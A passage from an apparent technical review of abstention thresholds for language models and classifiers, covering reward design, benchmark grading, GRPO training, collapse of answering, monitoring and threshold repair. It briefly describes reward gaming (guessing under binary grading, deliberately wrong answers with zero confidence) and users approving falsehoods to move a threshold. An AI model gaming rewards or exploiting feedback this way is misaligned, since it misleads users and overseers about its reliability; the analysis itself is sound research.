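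The adversary in these proofs controls the questions, and the guarantee applies to errors as the feedback reports them. Lee and colleagues tested what happens when the feedback is wrong, again with Natural Questions and a 20% target. When they marked 20% of Llama's wrong answers as correct, its true error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.3%. Marking 20% of GPT-5.4's correct answers as wrong raised its error rate from 18.1% to 22.4%, even though it probably made the system more cautious. With that much noise, about 32% of the answers with the highest score would seem to be wrong, so the method would move towards abstaining on everything, and the answers from the learning period would again dominate the measured error rate.

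These mistakes were random, but users who wanted the system to repeat a particular falsehood could approve it every time, and the threshold would fall as if those answers were correct. The bound would still hold for the reported errors, however many of the answers were false.

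## Training language models to abstain

The methods so far adjust a threshold outside the system without changing its answers. A language model can also learn to write "I don't know" itself. The operator then has no confidence score to check or threshold to adjust, but the model still behaves as if it had a threshold, because it answers some questions and declines others. That implicit threshold depends on the training examples and rewards.

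Developers usually have reference answers to the training questions, so they can make the model attempt every question and check the result. This gives them full feedback, which is an advantage over the operator of a deployed system. If only correct answers count, the developer chose to grade or filter the responses that way.

### Thresholds implied by rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model responds to a question, a grader awards points, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer −λ and an abstention r. Chow's rule covers the case r = 0. For any r, the same calculation shows that answering pays when the probability p of being correct satisfies

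p > (r + λ) / (1 + λ)

Some examples:

| Correct | Wrong | Abstention | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

If wrong answers and abstentions score the same, the threshold is zero and any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. This holds whether both score 0 or both lose a point, so penalising wrong answers raises the threshold only if abstentions are penalised less.

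### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may give an abstention fewer points than a fair answer containing invented facts.

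Suppose two models can each reliably answer 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first abstains, while the second guesses and gets 3 right and 27 wrong. The second model scores 73 to the first's 70 when only correct answers count, but its score falls to 46 if each wrong answer loses a point.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but argues that developers choose training methods that raise benchmark scores. Some errors also arise earlier, during pretraining. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model will probably invent at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. Later training can remove such errors, but binary grading gives developers little reason to remove them.

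Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence target t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. For a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints this as 2). This penalty is the λ at which Chow's rule gives a threshold of t. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call this an open rubric in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It tests whether a model abstains more often when the penalty rises, and a single model can be the best at every target. If the test doesn't state the penalty, a model that abstains the right amount for one penalty will abstain too much or too little for another.

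Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall and scores each model by its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so λ is 1. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 58.5% right and 4.5% wrong. The next table shows how Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 would score under other penalties if their responses didn't change.

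| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly answered | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 68 | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.5% | 4.5% | 37% | 58.5 | 54 | 40.5 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half a point. Excluding partial answers, its selective risk is about 24%, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Selective risk differs from the "hallucination rate" that Artificial Analysis publishes, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't correct. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%.

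When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference in scores. But a net score can rise because a model knows more or because it is better at choosing when to abstain, and these results don't separate the two.

### Training on correct samples only

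A simple way to improve a model is to sample many responses to each question, keep the correct ones and fine-tune the model on them. Suppose a model responds 100 times to a hard question. It abstains 60 times, answers correctly 4 times and answers wrongly 36 times. The developer keeps the 4 correct responses.

Filtering raises the share of responses that are answers from 40% to 100%. Taking 10,000 samples would leave about 400 correct answers but still no abstentions, because "I don't know" never matches a reference answer. Adding more questions wouldn't produce any abstentions either, for the same reason. Filtering also removes the 36 wrong answers, and with them the evidence that only one in ten of the model's answers was correct.

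From the 4 remaining examples, the model can learn both the answer to this question and that it should answer questions of this kind. Only the second lesson applies to a new question whose answer it doesn't know. If the model went from answering 40% of such questions to all of them, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, its correct answers per 100 questions would rise from 4 to 10 and its wrong answers from 36 to 90.

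The filter necessarily excludes abstentions, but the rise to 90 wrong answers is calculated, not measured. A few examples might change the model's habits only slightly, and other training data might contain enough abstentions to preserve them. The direction of change is the same as for a step rule that adjusts the threshold only after correct answers, which also has nothing to reverse the movement.

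Developers can put abstentions back into the training data. R-Tuning, an early method, tests the model on the training questions and attaches an expression of uncertainty to those it can't answer. These labels reflect what the model could do when the developer collected them, so they go out of date as training changes the model.

### Group-normalised training on the same samples

Many developers train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response gets an advantage:

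advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In practice, groups often have 8 to 64 responses, but treating the 100 samples as one group gives the following advantages.

| Rewards (correct, wrong, abstain) | Each of 4 correct answers | Each of 36 wrong answers | Each of 60 abstentions | Sum over all 40 answers |
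|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | +4.90 | −0.20 | −0.20 | +12.2 |
| 1, −1, 0 | +2.42 | −1.25 | +0.59 | −35.2 |
| 1, −4, 0 | +1.22 | −1.33 | +0.71 | −42.9 |

With binary rewards, an abstention gets the same reward as a wrong answer. The 4 correct answers outweigh the 36 wrong ones, so the model becomes more likely to answer. For a large group, the average update has the same direction as fine-tuning on the 4 correct samples. Subtracting the group average makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change which behaviour they favour. A 1-point penalty for wrong answers is enough to reverse the direction on this question, because abstaining then has a higher reward than the average answer.

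If every response in a group is an abstention, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about whether abstaining was right. Raising the reward for abstaining makes no difference, since the average rises with it. With eight responses per group, a model that abstains 99% of the time will produce such a group 92% of the time.

A group in which every response is an answer is just as uninformative about abstention, because the penalty cancels out (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*). If two of eight answers are correct, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.73 and the six wrong ones −0.58, whether λ is 0 or 100. Training therefore does not directly encourage a model that never abstains to start, however large the penalty.

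This is why Yang and colleagues began their reinforcement learning with a warm-up stage, which used only questions that the model chose to solve in some samples and delegate in others. They then continued training on the full set of questions.

The size of the penalty also cancels out when answers are rare. Suppose one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions with a reward of 0. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the answer's advantage is √7 if it is correct and −√7 if it is wrong, for any λ. On average, this encourages the model to answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A developer who set λ = 4 to get a threshold of 0.8 would therefore be training towards a threshold of 0.5 on any question the model rarely answers.

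### Measured losses of abstention

Several teams have measured the effects of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer received 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal received 0, although every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

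Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems in a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. None of the four trained models refused more than 16% of the questions in any of the three unanswerable test sets, and most refusal rates were close to zero.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, made by removing or contradicting key information. The model earned the point on these only by refusing to answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It also refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, although all the training problems were mathematical. Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell by up to 10 on one set of 40 questions. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the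 problems were unanswerable and needed 30%.

The share of unanswerable problems also implies a confidence threshold for answering. If a share u of the problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, refusing earns an average reward of u and answering earns (1 − u)p, where p is the chance of solving an answerable problem. Answering earns more when p exceeds u/(1 − u), which is 11% for a share of 10% and 43% for a share of 30%. At 50%, the model would do best to refuse everything. The real models could partly tell the problems apart, and even at a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on answerable problems fell only from about 55% to 45%.

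However, all the answerable test questions in the study were mathematical. The models may also have started refusing factual questions they could have answered, which the 94% refusal rate wouldn't show because it was measured only on unanswerable questions.

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of questions. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer definitively because the answer is unknown, subjective or out of date, the question rests on a false premise, or necessary details are missing. They tested 20 models, most from 2024 and early 2025. A small language model judged whether each response was an abstention, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

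Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained correctly 24% less often on average than the models they were built from. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had improved accuracy. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

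Those two models provide only indirect evidence about the effect of a reward, because their developers made them by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by a larger model, DeepSeek R1. The Tülu 3 models provide more direct evidence, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. On most types of question, abstention improved through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, then declined after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues hypothesise that optimising for a clear-cut reward harms the handling of uncertain questions.

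The models often recognised the problem, expressing doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but failed to abstain. This suggests that training can suppress abstention without removing the information needed to decide when to abstain.

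Terven and colleagues ran the most direct test of the reward. In an earlier phase of their work, they trained three models on factual questions, using either binary rewards or a penalty tied to a stated confidence threshold. They then scored every model with the penalty. On both test sets, all three models scored higher after training with the penalty than after training with binary rewards, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.034 after training with the penalty and −0.133 after training with binary rewards.

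Training for accuracy can also damage the confidence score that an explicit threshold needs. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points on every dataset. But for Llama-3.1-8B, scores based on the model's own probabilities, its self-assessment or the agreement among its samples often became much worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A probe, which is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is correct, held up better after being refitted to the trained model.

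The experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Terven and colleagues, and the last stage of Tülu 3, measure the effect of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct responses. The results support the direction of the effect in the earlier calculation about fine-tuning on filtered samples, but they don't measure the size of that effect.

### When a penalty silences the model

Penalizing wrong answers encourages a model to abstain, but training can make it abstain too often. Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using factual questions from two benchmarks. They mixed easy and hard questions so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model's first token had to indicate whether it would answer or refuse, so they could measure the exact probability of each.

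The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that weren't in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability that the model would answer them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, and by step 8,000 it was below 0.00003. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. This happened in all three training runs. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000.

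The explanation starts with the fact that a model doesn't have a separate setting for each question. Losing points on hard questions lowers its general tendency to answer, which affects easy questions too. If the model answers with probability π, any update to that tendency is multiplied by

π(1 − π)

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.00002 when it answers one question in 50,000. By then the model almost never answers even the easy questions that would earn it points, so the reward can't train it to start answering again.

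Developers usually add a second term, the KL penalty, meant to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on the decision to answer contains the same factor as the reward's effect, so the two fade together. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so a developer watching only that number would see steady improvement.

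The collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to a median of 1.0 and a mean of 0.65. The researchers had designed the question mix to meet the conditions for collapse, and they haven't tested models that refuse in their own words. Methods that use a penalty of λ = 1 have reduced errors without making the model stop answering, possibly because their training questions were easier on average. With this penalty, answering every question loses points only if less than half the answers are right.

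Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training altogether. The model has to answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is

α · Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, which is best on average when c equals the true chance of being correct. The operator then applies a threshold to c after training, and can change it at any time.

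The weight α has to be greater than 1. Suppose α is 0 and the model answers some kind of question correctly 30% of the time. If it reports 30% confidence, its average reward is 0.79, but it could get a reward of 1 by always giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the average reward for being right 30% of the time and reporting 30% confidence is 1.39, while the reward for deliberately answering wrong is still 1.

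With α = 2 and the same mix of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These experiments took the confidence from a linear readout of the model's internal state, so they don't show that a model would learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

### Trained abstention and explicit thresholds at matched coverage

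A model trained to abstain has one coverage level, while an explicit threshold can be adjusted to produce any level. The trained model may give fewer wrong answers only because it answers less often, so Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that both systems answered the same share of questions, then compared their selective risk.

They also separated two reasons why a trained model might do better, namely better decisions about when to abstain and better answers. Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 30 questions, including 24 that it previously got wrong. Among the 70 it still answers, it corrects 6 old mistakes and makes 2 new ones. That leaves 40 − 24 − 6 + 2 = 12 wrong answers out of 70, a risk of 17%. If a threshold on the original model withheld the same 30 questions, it would leave 16 wrong answers, a risk of 23%. Both abstain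 on the same questions, so the whole difference comes from better answers.

Experiments on three models and three factual benchmarks, with TruthRL as the main trained method, gave much the same result. TruthRL gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and, by default, 0 for an abstention. The original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and 84.6% of those declined using a threshold on agreement in meaning among sampled answers. TruthRL still had lower risk than the threshold at the same coverage, because training had also improved its answers.

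Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and applied a threshold to the resulting models. The table gives the average selective risk over the nine model-benchmark pairs. Each row is measured at the trained method's own coverage, and both thresholds use scores from the probe.

| Trained method | Trained abstention | Threshold on the original model | Threshold after accuracy training |
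|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, default reward | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO, a reinforcement learning method from 2026 | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

The thresholds clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO but nearly tied with TruthRL. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, accuracy training with a threshold had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons and was 1.5 percentage points better on average. That average advantage comes entirely from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where the gap was 5 points. TruthRL was slightly better on the other two models.

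The same three versions of TruthRL also show how poorly a reward can control coverage. They gave 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points for an abstention, which implies thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so coverage should have increased considerably from one version to the next. But in eight of the nine settings, it varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on the PopQA benchmark, it fell from 45.5% to 38.2% as the reward for abstaining decreased. The models didn't reach the implied thresholds, which are the ones an ideal learner would adopt.

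Terven and colleagues used a single larger model, Qwen3-14B, and trained four versions of it by reinforcement learning to answer or abstain based on a confidence threshold given in the prompt. For comparison, they kept the original model's answers unchanged and trained a separate selector to estimate the probability that each was correct. They calibrated the selector on 500 other questions and withheld any answer whose estimated probability was at or below the threshold.

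One trained version had almost the same coverage as the selector, although this was not by design. Averaged over requested thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, it answered 31.0% of TriviaQA questions and got 25.7% of those answers wrong, while the selector answered 30.9% and got 14.5% wrong. When the requested threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the selector's coverage dropped from about 41% to 21%. The coverage of another version, which was trained on every question at three different thresholds, dropped by only 2 points.

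This comparison favours the selector, which learned from 2,000 questions, while the reinforcement learning used only 504 because the researchers had cut the number to save computing time. The grader also accepted only exact matches with the reference answers, and a partial human check found 40 correct responses that it had marked wrong. Correcting those labels hardly changed the selector's advantage over a threshold on the original model's confidence.

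On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the selector calibrated on TriviaQA answered 9.5% of the questions, got 43% of those answers wrong, and scored worse than it would have by abstaining on everything. The versions trained by reinforcement learning scored even lower. An explicit threshold has to be recalibrated when the questions change, but this requires only some new labels, whereas changing a trained model's behaviour requires retraining it.

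The case for training is stronger when the model has to decide before it answers. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, models trained to choose between solving and delegating scored 0.84 to 0.85 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives both decisions equal weight. A separate probe that used only the question scored 0.70 to 0.71. The trained models also kept their full problem-solving ability, while models fine-tuned only on "solve" or "delegate" labels lost about two thirds of their ability in mathematics.

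The gap nearly closes if the threshold can use finished answers. For Qwen3-4B, agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78 and the trained decision scored 0.80. But the trained model needed only about 151 tokens to decide, so training can be worthwhile for the tokens it saves, even if the decisions are hardly better.

An explicit threshold withholds answers the model has already produced, so the operator can still have them checked. A model that replies "I don't know" leaves nothing to check unless the operator makes it try again. Adding a threshold to such a model can reduce its coverage further but can't recover the answers it never gave.

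### Questions with no right answer

The two October 2026 comparisons, by Zhang and colleagues and by Terven and colleagues, used factual questions with known answers. Many real questions don't have known answers. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight.

In principle, any positive threshold should block an answer in this case, because no specific dose can be justified and the chance of a correct answer is therefore zero. But the confidence score may still be high. Terven and colleagues note that methods based on agreement among samples can miss consistent mistakes. If every sampled answer is based on a 10 kg dog, they will all agree on 50 mg. A false premise can have the same effect if every answer is based on it.

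Even a perfect score could only lead the system to withhold the dose. It would help the owner more to be asked the dog's weight, and someone who asks a question with a false premise needs a correction. A model can learn to give both kinds of response, which a threshold can't produce. Shi and colleagues found encouraging evidence that training on unanswerable mathematics also taught models to decline unanswerable factual questions. But they rewarded only the fixed reply "I don't know", which would leave the dog's owner no better informed than a blocked answer.

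An easier option is to describe these situations in the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often when they should, without causing many unnecessary refusals. They doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty.

A selector could also learn to give low scores to answers that rest on missing information or a false premise, if its training data included enough such answers. Neither October paper tested this, so their results in favour of explicit thresholds apply to questions that have an answer the model may not know. For questions that lack necessary details or contain a false premise, an operator could train the model to ask for the details or challenge the premise, and still apply a threshold to the answers it gives.

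## Checking and repairing a threshold in use

Someone who takes over an abstaining system usually inherits a threshold, a log of questions and scores, and a running count of the answers that users confirmed. The count is a poor guide to whether the threshold is well set, because it can rise while accuracy falls. In the running example, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 raises the number of correct answers per 1,000 questions from 180 to 320. If users confirm 30% of correct answers, confirmations rise from 54 to 96. But wrong answers rise from 20 to 80, and accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

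The number of correct answers rises because the system answers twice as many questions. Almost any increase in coverage will raise this number, since even a bad batch of extra answers includes some correct ones.

### Five checks, in order

The new operator can learn more from these checks:

1. Plot coverage week by week, together with the threshold and the share of questions that score above the original threshold.
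2. Label a random sample of the answers given and calculate their error rate.
3. Label a separate sample of answers that scored just above the threshold.
4. Label a sample of withheld answers, especially those just below the threshold, and weight them by their chance of selection ("Learning when only answered questions are checked").
5. Divide the number of confirmations by the number of answers given.

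Coverage is the first thing to check because measuring it requires no labels. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) gives an idea of how much it should vary. The researchers set thresholds for a target abstention rate on half of a test set and applied them to the other half, where the actual rate differed from the target by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. In the running example, a week with 1,000 questions will normally have coverage within 2.5 points of 20%. A larger change, or a small one that persists for weeks, needs an explanation.

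*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Google's mammography system ran silently at two London screening services in 2023, with a threshold based on images from 2016. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed the high rates after about two weeks and raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Tracking the flag rate was useful because they couldn't have waited for the error rate, since a cancer that screening misses may not appear for years. But the flag rates varied so much from week to week that a smaller drift would have been hard to see.

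The confirmation rate comes last because too many things can change it. Unlike the count, it at least moves in the right direction, dropping from 27% to 24% when the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6. But the operator needs about 1,300 answers to detect that drop reliably, and users becoming slightly less willing to respond would produce the same drop.

### Matching the pattern to a cause

The next table shows how several faults would appear in the running example. "Just above" and "just below" mean within 0.05 of the current threshold.

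| What changed | Questions scoring 0.8 or more | Coverage | Error rate of answers | Error rate just above | Accuracy just below | Confirmations per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 0.8) | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17.5% | 77.5% | 27 |
| Update rule lowered the threshold to 0.6 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 37.5% | 57.5% | 24 |
| Update rule raised the threshold to 0.95 | 20% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 29 |
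| Questions became harder | 4% | 4% | 13% | 18% | 77% | 26 |
| Scores became 0.1 too high | 30% | 30% | 15% | 27.5% | 67.5% | 25.5 |
| Scores became random for half the questions | 20% | 20% | 30% | 34% | 64% | 21 |
| Users confirm 20% of correct answers, not 30% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17.5% | 77.5% | 18 |

If coverage has changed but the share of questions scoring above 0.8 hasn't, the update rule has moved the threshold. A lower threshold suggests a step rule that uses only correct answers. If the threshold has risen, the likely cause is a re-estimation rule that cuts off the lowest scores on its own list. A rise improves both the error rate and the confirmation rate, but checking the withheld answers reveals it, since 92.5% of those just below the threshold are correct.

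If the share above 0.8 has changed too, either the questions or the scores are different. The operator can tell which by checking accuracy at a given score. When the questions become harder but the score stays calibrated, answers scoring 0.80 to 0.85 are still wrong about 18% of the time. When the score is inflated, their error rate rises to 27.5%. In that case, the operator can rerun some old labelled questions. If their scores have changed, a new model or prompt is probably responsible. If they haven't, the right answers may have changed, or the new questions may be of a kind for which the score is unreliable.

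The hardest fault to notice is a confidence score that no longer ranks answers well, because coverage can stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that an operator without labels can detect a change in the inputs, but not a change in how inputs relate to the right answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a ranking failure in models that interpret satellite images. As the researchers degraded the images, the accuracy gained by abstaining on the least confident 10% of answers shrank to zero, and became negative for the most overconfident models, but the models' confidence didn't reveal the problem.

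For a system that chooses from fixed options, the operator can also compare how often it picks each option now with how often it did in the past. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language models. A statistical test on windows of 50 decisions caught 95% to 99% of the changes in the mix of right answers that confidence-based monitors had missed.

### How many labels an audit needs

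Suppose the error rate should be 10% and the operator wants to know if it has risen to 15%. Labeling 270 randomly chosen answers is about enough. If the operator raises an alarm at 36 errors or more, a system with a 10% error rate will trigger it about 5% of the time and one with a 15% error rate about 80% of the time. With 100 labels and the same limit on false alarms, the operator would detect the higher rate only 43% of the time. Distinguishing 10% from 12% takes about 1,500 labels.

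Even without an alarm, the error rate may be too high. With 30 errors or fewer in 270, the operator can rule out an error rate of 15% with 95% confidence. With 31 to 35 errors, the sample is compatible with both 10% and 15%, so the operator needs more labels.

The answers just above the threshold need their own sample because they make up a small part of the total. Suppose the error rate of answers scoring 0.80 to 0.85 rises from 17.5% to 27.5%, and nothing else changes. These are a quarter of the answers given, so the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 12.5%. Detecting the change takes about 950 labels if the sample comes from all answers given, but about 100 if it comes from that range.

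Repeated audits cause false alarms. An operator who labels 270 answers every week will get two or three a year from a healthy system. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a test that allows for continuous checking, so the chance of a false alarm at any time stays below a chosen limit. They also stretch the labels by adding automatic ones. Suppose a language model grades 5,000 answers and marks 8% wrong. On 270 answers that people have also graded, it marks 9% wrong and the people mark 12% wrong. The corrected estimate is

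8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%

The correction keeps the estimate unbiased even if the automatic grader is poor, but a poor grader saves few labels. The alarm depends on the average error rate since monitoring began, so a system with a long good record can get much worse before the alarm responds. For example, nine weeks at 10% followed by one at 30% give an average of only 12%.

Small changes can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 2.5% of a classifier's confident correct answers into errors and labelled 5% of its traffic. Their monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes in only 11.3% of runs.

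### Can a new threshold fix it?

Moving the threshold helps only if the score still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. It did in the mammography trial, where the system's AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so Kelly and colleagues only had to change the threshold.

*X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its model flags program functions that may contain security flaws. With a threshold chosen on earlier code, the model missed every vulnerable function in a set of later code, in all five training runs. Its AUROC was still 0.78, so with a different threshold the scores could still have helped separate vulnerable functions from safe ones. The model was right about 96.6% of the functions because nearly all of them were safe, so its overall accuracy hid the failure, as the count of confirmations did in the earlier case. Another measure of ranking had also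 worsened, so a new threshold probably wouldn't have restored the original performance.

Recalibration may not help if the confidence score no longer ranks predictions correctly. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, studied film recommendations using a confidence score based on how many ratings the system had for each user and film. Tastes change, so having many old ratings doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Doku recalibrated the score on each block of 5,000 ratings before applying it to the next. Recalibration made practically no difference in the last three of the four blocks. The average prediction error across all four was slightly higher than without recalibration, but only because of the first block, which had no earlier block to learn from.

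Measuring confidence by the disagreement among several models worked better. The evidence of failure comes from a single dataset, but Doku recommends an easy check, which is to divide the labelled answers into score bands and see whether accuracy rises from each band to the next. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling, a standard way to correct overconfident probabilities, improved calibration but not the choice of which answers to give. Combining several models improved both.

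### The repair

The repair has five steps.

1. Stop all automatic updates to the threshold. If the rule caused the drift and the questions and scores are unchanged, go back to the last threshold that someone checked against labels.
2. Label a random sample of recent questions on both sides of the threshold, with extra labels near it. Record each question's chance of selection.
3. Compare accuracy across score bands. If it doesn't rise with the score, replace the score before doing anything else.
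4. Choose a new threshold for the intended target, using a confidence bound if the target is a risk limit ("Setting the threshold from a fully labelled sample"). Test it on labels that played no part in the choice.
5. Restart updates with a rule that responds to both correct and wrong answers.

A more cautious threshold needs fewer labels in step 4. Priye and colleagues calculate that if a threshold's true error rate is 5%, the operator needs 179 labelled answers above it for an 80% chance of certifying a 10% limit. In the running example, a threshold of 0.9 has that error rate. By the same method, a threshold of 0.86 needs about 560 labelled answers and one of 0.84 needs about 1,300. An operator in a hurry can start at 0.9 and lower the threshold as more labels arrive.

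Reusing labels from the original calibration to save money can do more harm than good if the questions have changed. When Salem and colleagues moved a threshold from one benchmark to another, adding the old labels to 500 new ones cut coverage from 70.4% to 41.7%. Pooling old and new labels helped only when there were 50 new labels or fewer.

A successful repair may still leave the system answering far fewer questions. Priye and colleagues turned 5% of confident correct answers into errors and then recalibrated with fresh labels. Accuracy recovered to 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%, about half its earlier level. When they turned 10% into errors, they could not certify any threshold.

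The operator can use the test in step 4 to reject a new threshold as well as to accept one. Saeed and colleagues apply a similar rule to updates of the model itself. They keep an update only if it brings a statistically significant gain on held-out questions from the new period and lowers accuracy on older ones by no more than 5 points. Otherwise they restore the previous version. The drawback is that the larger of their two main models ended 0.4 to 1.4 points behind models updated without such a test.

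For a 10% risk limit, step 5 can use the 1:9 step rule described earlier, with reviewers' labels on a random sample of answers instead of users' reports. If reviewers label 5% of answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.78 with the smaller steps used earlier would take about 38,000 questions instead of 1,900. This delay matters less after a repair, since the threshold starts near the right value and the weekly plot of coverage can reveal many sudden changes. Capping the threshold below the highest scores and labelling a few abstentions will keep it from getting stuck.

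Le and Huynh recommend storing the threshold with its calibration data, the date and the validation conditions. The next person to inherit the system can then compare the log with this record.

### Uneven errors across kinds of question

A threshold can pass all these checks and still work badly for some users. If 90% of answers concern common topics with an 8% error rate, and 10% concern a rare topic with a 28% error rate, the overall error rate is 10%. Messoudi and Mansar found that the average gap between a model's scores and the true frequencies was 3.4 percentage points on one moderation dataset and 29 points on a set of scientific documents. If users asked about both kinds of material, the same threshold would produce very different error rates on each.

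Abstention can also widen the gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested image and text classifiers on five datasets. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. When the task was to predict hair colour from photographs, a stricter threshold lowered the worst group's accuracy.

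This happens when a model has learned a misleading shortcut. Many X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs show a chest tube, which is a common treatment. A model that relies on the tube can be confidently wrong about untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Suppose it is right about 50 of 100 such patients, but only 10 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones score above the threshold. Abstaining on the rest lowers its accuracy from 50% to 33%. Raising the threshold for this group would lower accuracy further, so the operator should send these cases to a doctor until a better score is available.

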